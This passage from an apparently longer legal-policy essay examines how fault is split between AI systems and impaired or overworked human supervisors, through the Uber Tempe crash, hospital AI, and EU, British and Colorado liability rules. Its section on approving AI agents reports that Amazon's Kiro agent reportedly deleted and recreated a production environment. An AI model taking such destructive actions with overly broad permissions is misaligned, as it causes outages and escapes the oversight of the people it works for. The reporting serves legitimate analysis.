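If one company runs the AI system and employs its supervisor, the method of dividing the joint crashes hardly matters in a civil suit, because the company is liable for both shares. With the invented crash rates, those shares add up to 96 percent under any of the divisions.

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Panella (2021), in *Spencer v. Johnson*, gives Pennsylvania's usual test. The act must be the kind of thing the employee was hired to do, happen largely within the authorized time and place, and be meant at least partly to serve the employer. A nurse who misreads a dose because she is drunk is still doing her job, though badly, so the hospital normally pays.

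An employer can also be *directly* liable for its own negligence, such as ordering the double shift that left the nurse too tired to read the dose. This matters most when the employee did nothing wrong. If any careful nurse would have missed the error at that hour, she wasn't negligent, so the hospital can't be liable for her negligence and the patient's claim depends on what the hospital itself did.

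An employer's responsibility for both failures in a chain also weakens the defense that neither was a but-for cause. If the hospital was responsible for both the silent alarm and the sleeping nurse, a court could compare what happened with what would have happened if the hospital had prevented both failures, in which case the patient would have survived.

### How 45 percent became 100

Spencer v. Johnson involved a drunk driver and an employer's lack of oversight, but no AI. In October 2014, after drinking 120 ounces of beer, Cleveland Johnson decided to move the car his wife, Tina, used, which was sticking out over a sidewalk in Philadelphia. The car belonged to the labor union that employed her. Johnson's license had been suspended since 1989. He hit Keith Spencer, who was lawfully in a crosswalk, and left him with permanent brain damage.

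The jury put 36 percent of the liability on Cleveland, the drunk driver, 19 percent on Tina and 45 percent on the union, and set the damages at $12.98 million. The trial judge ordered the union to pay only its own 45 percent. The appeals court added Tina's share because the union was liable for her conduct as her employer. That brought the union's share to 64 percent, above Pennsylvania's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability, so Spencer could collect all the damages from the union, including Cleveland's share.

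| What the union answers for | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Its own negligence | 45% | $5.84 million |
| Its own and its employee's | 64% | $8.31 million |
| The whole judgment, because 64% is over the threshold | 100% | $12.98 million |

Tina's 19 percent share was worth only $2.47 million, but it increased what the union owed by $7.14 million. The same could happen to a company that runs an AI system in Pennsylvania. If a jury assigned 45 percent of the fault to the company for a bad design and 19 percent to the employee who was supposed to be watching the system, the company could also owe the shares of everyone else at fault.

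The decision stretches what counts as being at work. Tina was at a family gathering, and Panella accepted that her visit had nothing to do with union business. But the union had given her the car because she was on call at all hours, and the court thought a jury could find from this that she was acting within her job. The jury was never asked to decide that question, and the court held this against the union, which could have requested it on the verdict form. The full court declined to rehear the case in May 2021, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021). The union's insurer then paid $15.78 million to settle, Messa Law reports.

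Surprisingly, the jury gave a larger share of the blame to the union, which had no written policy on its cars and no formal way of learning who drove them, than to the driver, who admitted that he had been too drunk to drive. Tina and the union both protested that 36 percent for the driver was shockingly low. This is only one verdict, but it shows that a driver's drunkenness does not always keep jurors from considering an organization's failings. Perhaps the jurors were looking for someone who could pay, though research by Valerie Hans, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found no support for a simple version of that theory.

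### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the system, ran the car and employed the safety operator in the driver's seat.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes failures by both the system and the operator. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicyclist, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted where she was going. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before emergency braking, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber relied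 on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down toward her phone until about a second before impact. The Board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

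Several of Uber's decisions had made the operator's job harder or her failure more dangerous:

- About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that GM's Cruise used two.
- It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Later tests suggested that these might have prevented the crash or softened it.
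- It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The checks it did make over about ten months caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.
- It had the lone operator log events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

These decisions are harder to blame for her distraction. She was rested, had been driving for only 45 minutes, and had been trained on a rule against using phones. Records show that a television program began streaming to her phone at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why it was playing. Boredom from earlier trips might explain it, because she had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A colleague in the next seat would probably have discouraged her from watching. Camera checks would have helped only if she had done this before or had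 expected to get caught.

The Board ruled out alcohol and drugs as factors on rather thin evidence. A police officer trained to recognize drug impairment examined the operator at the scene and found no grounds for a test. Uber's policy required a test after a crash, and an Uber supervisor was at the scene, but nobody asked her to take one. An employer that skips such a test gives up evidence that might have cleared its employee or shifted blame onto her.

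An employer can pay civil damages for an employee's negligence, but it cannot take over the employee's criminal conviction. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for it, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The term fits the lack of charges against Uber better than it fits the Board's findings, which criticize the company at length. By any account, Vasquez also bore some of the blame.

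Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no jury divided the fault. Arizona generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, but an employer is also liable for its employees' shares. If a jury had assigned 50 percent of the fault to the operator, 30 percent to Uber and 20 percent to Herzberg, Uber would have owed 80 percent of the damages. Shifting fault between Uber and the operator would not have changed that total. Uber would have owed less only if the jury had assigned more fault to Herzberg, so in civil court a company in this position gains more from blaming the victim than from blaming its own employee.

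### A tired clinician and a wrong recommendation

Hospitals often buy their AI from outside developers, so blame again has to be split between the hospital and its staff on one side and the developer on the other.

Fatigue measurably increases medical errors. In a trial published in 2004 by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, interns in intensive care made 36 percent more serious errors on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule with shorter shifts. They also made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors. The traditional schedule accounts for about 26 percent of the serious errors made under it, but 82 percent of the serious diagnostic errors, by the formula for attributable fractions. Under a doubling-of-risk rule, a patient with a missed diagnosis could use this trial against the hospital, while a patient with some other injury would need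 more evidence.

Shorter shifts are not enough if each doctor then has more patients. In a later trial by Landrigan's group, published in 2020, doctors in six children's intensive care units made more serious errors after their hospitals dropped the 24-hour shifts. Each doctor was also looking after more patients, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. The hospital sets both the length of the shift and the number of patients.

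Wrong advice from an AI system can do even more damage. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent. Neither this experiment nor the schedule trials tested tired readers who were getting wrong advice, so the error rate when both fail is unknown, as it is for drunk drivers using partial automation.

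The number of alerts matters too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Ignoring a reminder is not always a mistake, but a hospital that lets dozens of trivial alerts through trains its staff to dismiss important ones as well. The developer may share the blame if it chose the default settings.

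A patient harmed in these conditions could have a claim against the clinician for falling below the standard of a competent professional, the hospital for its schedule or alert settings, and the developer for a defective product. Suppose the loss is $1 million and a jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the clinician, 25 percent to the hospital and 35 percent to the developer.

| Doctor's position | Rule for defendants | Hospital can be made to pay |
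|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | Each pays its own share | $250,000 |
| Hospital employee | Each pays its own share | $650,000 |
| Hospital employee | Pennsylvania's 60% threshold | $1 million |

Many American doctors who work in hospitals are not employees, but courts often treat them as employees if the patient reasonably thought they were. The developer and the hospital can agree in advance on who bears which losses. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the division of losses between a developer and a deployer is therefore more a matter of contract law than of tort law.

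A claim about a hospital's own conduct can survive even when the claim about its staff fails. In Shiflett v. Lehigh Valley Health Network (2019), which Panella summarizes, a jury found both a nurse and the hospital negligent in the care of a knee-surgery patient and awarded more than $2 million. The claim based on the nurse's negligence had been filed too late, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the whole award because the hospital's own negligence could account for all of it.

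In some states, though, the employer can keep its own conduct away from the jury. In Diaz v. Carcamo (2011), a California jury had given 20 percent of the fault for a highway crash to a truck driver, 35 percent to his employer for hiring and keeping him, and 45 percent to another motorist. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that once an employer admits it must pay for its employee's negligence, the jury should not give the employer a separate share for negligent hiring or supervision. If courts applied this rule to a hospital, the hospital could accept the tired doctor's share and argue that the jury needn't hear how many hours it had made her work. The other defendants would lose most, since a jury that doesn't know about the schedule may give the developer a larger share.

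### Approving what an AI agent does

More and more employees supervise AI agents, programs that independently carry out tasks such as changing software. The employee may approve each action or, increasingly, set the agent's permissions and let it work.

People disagreed about who erred in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. In one region of mainland China, it affected a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. According to WIXX, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, and that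 the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Employees gave a different account. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, they said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Futurism reports that a senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention". Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access afterward.

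These accounts mostly agree on the facts. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, and so would a less drastic repair by the agent. In this backup arrangement, the broad permissions and the agent's choice were both but-for causes, so the causation tests do not require the choice implied by "user error, not AI." Amazon also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. That is surely true, but it does not show that an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment that day.

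Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, according to The Decoder. If mistakes are equally common with and without AI, the attributable fraction is zero. But testing that requires knowing how many changes and how many mistakes were made with and without AI, and Amazon's public statement gives neither number.

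The argument hardly mattered for civil liability, because Amazon made the agent, ran the service and employed the engineer. It does matter for Kiro's reputation, since Amazon also offers the tool to outside developers. If the same thing happened at a customer's company, "user error" would become a claim about which of two companies should pay. The argument also affects how the incident is recorded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) reports Amazon's denial, but its automated classification lists AI as the main cause.

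No report suggests that the engineer was drunk, tired or overworked, but Amazon still chose the working conditions. The company had set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week and was tracking their progress, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon required a second approval only after the outage, though it could have done so earlier.

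The same argument returned in March 2026, when Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in a week. One blocked checkout for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon said only one incident involved AI, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon was responsible for the wiki, the agent's deployment and the engineer's training, so naming the engineer explains very little about the incident.

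The note reportedly also said that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, but Amazon denied introducing such a rule. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objected that the company wanted more human checking from fewer people. A small calculation shows why that is a fair worry about any employer.

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour shift, two of them dangerous, and a proper check takes two minutes. One approver can check 240. She has to approve the other 160 unchecked or delay the work, and if she approves them, an average of 0.8 dangerous actions per shift get through however alert she is. If she is also drunk and misses half of the dangerous actions she checks, another 0.6 get through. Of the 1.4 failures per shift, the employer's staffing accounts for 57 percent and her drinking for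 43 percent.

In this example the two causes do not interact, so there are no joint cases to divide. In practice they would interact, because approving hundreds of items also tires the approver. The split for a particular failure would depend on whether she had opened that item, which the approval log may show.

### The duty to stop when unfit

Employers can answer that a doctor, a pilot or a test driver accepts a personal duty to the people she could hurt, including a duty to stop when she is not fit to continue. Patients would be worse off if a surgeon could operate half asleep and blame the schedule. The worker is also often the only person who knows how she feels. A month before the Tempe crash, Uber sent its supervisors a memo saying that operators who felt too tired could go home without punishment, although the NTSB found that the company had told operators nothing else about fatigue.

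The argument is convincing for alcohol and for the television program in Tempe, because no employer asked for either. It is weaker for exhaustion, because an employee who refuses a second shift may lose her job or leave her patients without care. Tired people are also poor judges of their own condition. When Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted volunteers to six hours of sleep or less a night for two weeks, the volunteers' performance kept getting worse, but they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. The court in Bushnell assumed that drivers get fair warning before they fall asleep. That may be true of someone nodding off at the wheel, but it is doubtful for someone who has become slow to notice errors on a screen.

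American transport rules make both the employee and the employer responsible for preventing impaired work. Truckers may not drive when they are too tired or ill to do so safely, and their companies may not require or permit them to. Similar rules cover airlines and their pilots. Under these rules, an employee's failure to stop does not excuse the employer that kept them working.

Outside regulated transport, courts disagree about whether an employer that exhausts its staff is liable to strangers they injure. In Faverty v. McDonald's (1995), an 18-year-old in Oregon worked an evening shift and then an overnight one, fell asleep driving home and hit another vehicle. The appeals court upheld a verdict against his employer for working him too long. In Brewster v. Rush-Presbyterian (2005), an Illinois hospital had kept an intern on duty for 34 hours before she fell asleep at the wheel and injured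 another driver. The court held that the hospital owed that driver no duty. Both employees had finished work, so the victims had to argue that the employers themselves were negligent. A patient injured by an exhausted doctor on duty has an easier case, because the hospital already owes that patient a duty of care and is liable for the doctor's negligence if it employs her.

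## Liability rules that move or avoid the split

When one employer is liable for both the AI system and its supervisor, dividing the fault between them hardly changes what the employer pays. When the liable parties are unrelated, legislatures can get a similar result by making one of them pay the victim in full and leaving the division for later.

In the earlier example, a jury set the Philadelphia families' losses at $10 million and split the fault 80/20 between the driver and Ford. If each paid only their own share, the families would get $2 million from Ford but perhaps only $30,000 of the driver's $8 million. That would cover about a fifth of their losses.

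### The EU makes the manufacturer pay in full

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, the families could collect all $10 million from Ford if they proved that a defect in the car helped cause the deaths. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under Article 13 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In the families' claim against Ford, the drunk driver is a third party.

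If the driver sued Ford over her own injuries, she would be the injured person, and Article 13 would let a court reduce or refuse her damages because of her own fault. A court could also reduce the families' damages if it found that the two men had been careless to stand on a highway.

After paying, Ford could try to recover part of the money from the driver under national law. The split would still matter in that claim, but Ford would bear the risk that she could not pay. That risk is smaller in Europe than in Pennsylvania, because EU law requires drivers to carry injury insurance of at least €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident.

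The rule about third parties replaces a similar article in the EU's 1985 directive. The larger changes are to the definition of a product, which now expressly includes software, and to what victims have to prove. Once a victim has proved a defect, courts must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

Applied to the Philadelphia crash, this presumption could matter more than Article 13. Suppose the families proved that Ford's driver monitor was defective because it mistook looking at a phone for watching the road. A collision with a stopped car is typical of that defect, so Ford would have to show that the driver was too drunk to respond to a better monitor. In an American court, the families would normally have to show that she would have responded. Nobody knows whether she would have, so whichever side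 has the burden of proof is likely to lose.

The families would still have to prove the defect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable uses of the product, which helps the families on the question of the phone. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a driver monitor or emergency braking, failed to do so. But a product is not defective just because a better one exists or appears later, so the families could not prove a defect just by showing that cars built to the American standard for 2029 will brake better.

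The new rules don't cover the actual car, which was built in or before 2022. They apply only to products that first reach the EU market, or first come into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and many are late. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Victims generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it.

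The directive also does not cover people and organizations that merely use a defective product, such as a hospital that overworks the doctor who checks its software. National law governs claims that they were careless. EU lawmakers are divided over whether to revive a separate proposal on AI liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

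Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who is hurt, and the victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2018). As in the EU, an injured person who was partly responsible may receive less. This part of the Act has been in force since April 2021.

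It would not cover the Philadelphia crash, because it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as capable of safely driving themselves. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it, and a Level 2 system always needs a person to monitor it. Ford has offered BlueCruise on the Mach-E in Britain since 2023, but as driver assistance.

If the crash had happened in Britain, the families would probably have been paid in full. British drivers must have unlimited cover for injuries to other people, and an insurer cannot refuse to pay victims because its customer was drunk. The insurer could then ask a court to make Ford contribute. Insurance alone solves most of the problem that makes the split so important in Pennsylvania.

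The insurer-pays rule would make more difference to the driver if the car were genuinely self-driving. Under ordinary law, a driver who causes her own injuries has nobody to sue unless she can show that somebody else was also at fault. But the law firm Browne Jacobson points out that a person in charge of the vehicle who partly caused the accident can still recover some compensation from the insurer under the 2018 Act.

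#### Immunity for a person who is not driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* limits the criminal liability of a *user-in-charge*, a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it because an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, she commits no offense "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". According to the law firm SHMA, each vehicle must instead have an authorized self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives.

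This immunity would not let her travel drunk. Driving over the alcohol limit is an offense however well the vehicle drives, and the Act treats the user-in-charge as a driver for matters outside the immunity. She has to stay fit to drive because the vehicle may signal her to take over.

The immunity could still greatly reduce her punishment. In Britain, causing death by careless driving while over the alcohol limit carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, while driving over the limit carries a maximum of six months. The more serious offense depends on how the vehicle was driven, so the immunity would probably cover it. A drunk user-in-charge whose car killed two people might then face a maximum of six months, the same as if no one had been hurt.

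That result is defensible if the system was meant to operate without her, because her drinking would not have contributed to the deaths. It is harder to defend if the car had prompted her to take over and she was too drunk to do it. The exceptions to the immunity matter most in such cases. These provisions did not take effect when the Act passed. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

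### Treating the software as a driver

British law separates cars that need a supervisor from cars that do not, and leaves Level 2 under the old rules. Law professor William Widen and automated-vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman want American states to write new rules for the cars in between. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), they propose a statute that would recognize four modes of operation: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. The statute would specify when the human in each mode can be contributorily negligent. They worry that without clear limits, companies could use the human's part in the driving to defeat claims by deserving victims.

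Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, turn this into draft legislation. They would create a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver", which would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. A company would have to pay the damages.

This would let the Philadelphia families compare the car with an attentive, sober driver instead of having to show that Ford could have built a better car in 2022. The car drove at 72 mph through a 45 mph zone and hit a stationary vehicle without braking, and the families could argue that such a driver would have done neither. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin avoiding the Elantra. If the Genesis hid the Elantra until the last two seconds, Ford could still argue that the computer's failure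 to brake was no worse than a good human driver's, but it could not make that argument about the speed.

The human driver already has to meet the same standard, and in Philadelphia she and the computer would probably both have fallen short. The proposal makes it easier for the families to establish that Ford should bear some of the fault, but a jury would still have to decide how much.

Widen and Koopman would also protect people who have to take over suddenly. For a set period during the handover, the human could not be contributorily negligent as a matter of law. This makes sense for a driver who gets a warning a fifth of a second before impact. But a legislature would have to say whether the rule also protects someone who was drunk before the period began. The Philadelphia driver was at fault more for drinking, speeding and looking at a phone long before the warning than for reacting slowly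 to it. If the rule covered that earlier conduct, she would be excused for it because the car warned her late.

Carmakers can reasonably object that they sell Level 2 systems on the understanding that a person will catch what the system misses, while this standard would require the system to drive as if nobody were there. Britain uses a similar benchmark, requiring authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. But it applies that benchmark to vehicles that need no supervisor, and uses it to decide which ones to allow on the road, not who pays after a crash. A company held to this liability standard might withdraw hands-free driving altogether. That would be a loss only if Level 2 prevents crashes, which the evidence so far does not show.

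### Colorado divides fault between companies

Colorado requires courts to divide fault between the developers and deployers of an AI tool, but only in claims of unlawful discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies this rule to automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It does not cover steering a car, so a crash like the one in Philadelphia would fall under the state's ordinary negligence rules.

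Suppose a lender's software unfairly gives applicants from one ethnic group low scores, and an employee at the end of a double shift approves a rejection without opening the file. A court sets the loss at $100,000 and puts 60 percent of the fault on the developer and 40 percent on the lender. The employee has no separate share, so her lapse would presumably count toward the lender's 40 percent. The statute creates no new joint and several liability, so the developer would normally pay $60,000 and the lender $40,000. If the lender had used the software for something the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to, the developer would pay nothing.

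The statute comes close to addressing impaired supervisors in its rules on appeals. A person who gets an unfavorable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. An exhausted employee who approves whatever the software recommends would not meet this definition. But the statute does not limit reviewers' hours or caseloads, which often cause such lapses.

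Colorado's law also restricts contracts, which a large developer could otherwise use to push its share of the damages onto a small customer. A clause that makes one company cover the damages for another's own discriminatory conduct will be void, but a developer can still use a contract to protect itself against uses it never intended. Both companies can buy insurance.

Colorado's governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. The state's draft rules in October kept the January date despite objections from Crenshaw (2026), who wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw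 wanted a delay of at least a year after the final rules appear.

### Criminal law does not divide guilt

In the criminal case against the Ford driver, the jury will decide whether she is guilty of each charge. It cannot assign her a percentage of guilt to account for Ford's part in the crash. Pennsylvania courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a direct and substantial factor in the death. If it was, other people's contributions are no excuse.

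Several people can each bear full criminal responsibility for one death. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pennsburg man is on trial for his alleged role* (2024) describes a case in which a woman died after an alleged street race near Philadelphia. Prosecutors argued that one driver was "equally responsible" even though the other driver's car hit her. If a jury convicted both men, one man's guilt would not halve the other's sentence.

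Someone else's conduct can still break the causal link. In Commonwealth v. Root (1961), a man raced another driver, who swerved into the path of a truck and died. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court overturned the surviving racer's conviction because the dead man's recklessness was the more direct cause. The Ford driver would find it hard to use this precedent, because her car failed to stop a collision that she was also supposed to prevent and did nothing new or reckless that led to the crash.

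Her better defense is doubt about causation. Prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If jurors thought there was a one in four chance that a sober driver would also have hit the Elantra, they could find in a civil case that her drinking caused the deaths, but they should acquit her of homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. This argument is weaker against the involuntary manslaughter charge, because prosecutors can rely on the drink, the phone and the speed together.

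At a preliminary hearing, a judge dismissed the charge of tampering with evidence but let the rest of the case go forward, according to Fox 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode*. Police had been unable to search the driver's phone because somebody had put it into "lost mode", and they could not establish who. A toxicologist estimated her blood alcohol at 0.15 at the time of the crash, which is within the NTSB's range. Her lawyer correctly objected that the calculation involves many assumptions. But the serum test alone converts to about 0.105 several hours after the crash, so he would probably have to show that she was still absorbing alcohol after the crash to bring her level at the time below 0.08.

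The court may not get an accurate account of the car. According to Fox 29, a police corporal testified that BlueCruise requires both hands on the wheel, but it is a hands-free system.

The case was still pending at the end of March 2026. If she is convicted on the drunk-driving homicide charge, the law requires at least three years in prison for each death. A judge who thought Ford deserved much of the blame could take that into account in sentencing but could not go below this minimum.

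### What each rule encourages people to do

Liability rules also affect how much care people take to prevent accidents. In the invented crash rates used earlier, impaired supervisors with faulty systems have 50 crashes per 100,000 hazards, and correcting the fault would prevent 40 of them. If each crash costs $1 million, the correction is worth $40 million. But a manufacturer that pays only a 44 percent responsibility share would owe $22 million for the 50 crashes, so it would refuse to spend $30 million on the correction, even though the total benefit is greater than that.

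To give both sides the right incentive, a court would have to charge the manufacturer for all 40 crashes it could have prevented and the supervisors for all 44 that staying sober would have prevented. These charges total $84 million for $50 million of harm, because crashes that either side could have prevented are counted twice, as in the attributable fractions. A court that divides the loss into shares adding up to 100 percent therefore has to charge at least one side less than the harm it could have prevented.

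Economists have proposed two ways to avoid this problem. One is to stop giving all the damages to the victim. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School proposed in 2020 that when all cars drive themselves, damages for accidents should go to the state. Each party could then be liable for the full loss without anyone being compensated twice.

The other approach is to use negligence as a threshold. Shavell showed in 1980 that if people can escape liability by taking proper care, they will usually take it, and whoever bears the remaining losses then has a reason to reduce them. Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi applied this idea to robots in 2022. Under their rule of *manufacturer residual liability*, a careless operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though everyone was careful. This gives operators a reason to be careful and manufacturers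 a reason to make safer robots.

Their rule would work well if a stroke had disabled the Philadelphia driver, because she would not have been negligent and Ford would pay for the whole loss. It works badly if the driver was drunk and has no money because, applied literally, it would free Ford from liability on the ground that she was careless. The last row of the table shows this result, using the same $10 million loss and assuming that the two men were not at fault.

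| Rule | Who pays the families | Families collect |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | Ford, and the driver's insurer up to its limit | $2.03 million |
| EU directive, if a defect in the car was a cause | Ford, which may claim part back from the driver | $10 million |
| British 2018 Act, if the car had been self-driving | The car's insurer, which may claim from Ford | $10 million |
| Manufacturer residual liability | The driver's insurer, up to its limit | $30,000 |

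These economic models assume that people know the risks, weigh them against the effort and expense of being careful, and can pay for the harm they do. They also assume that courts can recognize proper care. In 1986, Shavell himself examined what happens when people cannot pay, which economists call the *judgment-proof problem*. A driver with no savings loses no more from an $8 million judgment than from one for $100,000, so the larger sum gives her no extra reason to be careful.

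Alcohol undermines the other assumptions. A drunk person is bad at weighing risks, and a driver willing to risk prison and her own life is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit. The threat of liability might deter her earlier in the evening, when she decides whether to take her car to the bar. It cannot prevent a stroke, and it can do little about drowsiness in someone who does not realize how tired she is.

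Liability can influence a company more easily than a drunk driver. In 2011, Veda Rammohan and colleagues published a review of studies on American states that made bars liable for harm done by drunk customers. The typical study found about 6 percent fewer alcohol-related road deaths. A carmaker has less control over a driver's drinking than a bar does, but it can design the monitor and decide when to lock someone out of hands-free mode. If Ford had to pay the drunk driver's share as well as its own, it would have more reason to develop alcohol detection without waiting for the government to require it.

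The usual argument against full manufacturer liability is that it makes drivers less careful. This is a fair concern about sober drivers with savings, who might otherwise put their phones down for fear of a large bill, but a weak one about drivers who could not have paid anyway. Drivers also have other reasons to take care under the EU rule, since they can still face prosecution, higher insurance premiums and a claim by the manufacturer, and they receive less compensation if they are hurt themselves.

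Companies also complain that they would pay for harm they could not have prevented. That objection is wrong when the system is a backup, because a working system would have prevented all the harm. It is right in a chain, as in the case of the silent alarm and the drunk nurse, where making the manufacturer pay would raise the price of alarms without preventing the death. Sober customers would bear part of the cost, and some hospitals might buy fewer alarms.

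Nguyen and colleagues suggest a compromise for generative AI. States that normally make each defendant pay only its own share would make an exception for anyone who deploys or uses such a system without reasonable care, and that party could have to pay for the whole loss. A company would bear the risk that a reckless user has no money only if the company had been careless itself. If the same rule applied to cars, the finding of carelessness against Ford would be worth $8 million more to the families, and both sides would fight harder over it.

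## How incident statistics count shared failures

Regulators, insurers and researchers count crashes, and their totals influence which products an agency investigates and how dangerous people think AI is. Each total depends on a *counting rule*, which determines whether a database classifies an event as an AI incident and what cause it records. When an impaired supervisor and an AI system fail together, two reasonable rules can produce very different totals from the same events.

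### Counting every crash with the system on

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires carmakers to report certain crashes of cars with driving automation. They must report a crash involving a Level 2 system on a public road if it killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The system must also have been "engaged at any time during the period from 30 seconds immediately prior" to the crash.

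This rule counts crashes regardless of cause, whether or not the car made a mistake and whether the driver was drunk or sober. "Engaged" also includes a failed attempt to switch the system on. For example, the rule counts a crash in which a drunk driver runs into a Level 2 car that is waiting in traffic with its system on, if an airbag goes off in either car.

At 72 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in NHTSA's 30-second window. NHTSA keeps the window that long because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and because drivers can be confused about which of them is driving. The window also includes crashes in which the system switches off at the last moment, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the crash in Benavides. It inevitably includes some crashes in which the automation made no difference.

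That tradeoff is reasonable given NHTSA's purpose for the order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes an early-warning mechanism for safety defects that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of technologies. If the agency left out every crash with a drunk driver, it could miss a defect that shows up mostly when drivers are drunk.

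The rule has also changed. Until June 2025, a Level 2 crash counted if a vehicle had to be towed. That criterion now applies only to more highly automated vehicles, although the NTSB still lists it for Level 2 in its 2026 report on the Ford crashes. A drop in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would therefore not prove that the cars had become safer.

### Counting by cause

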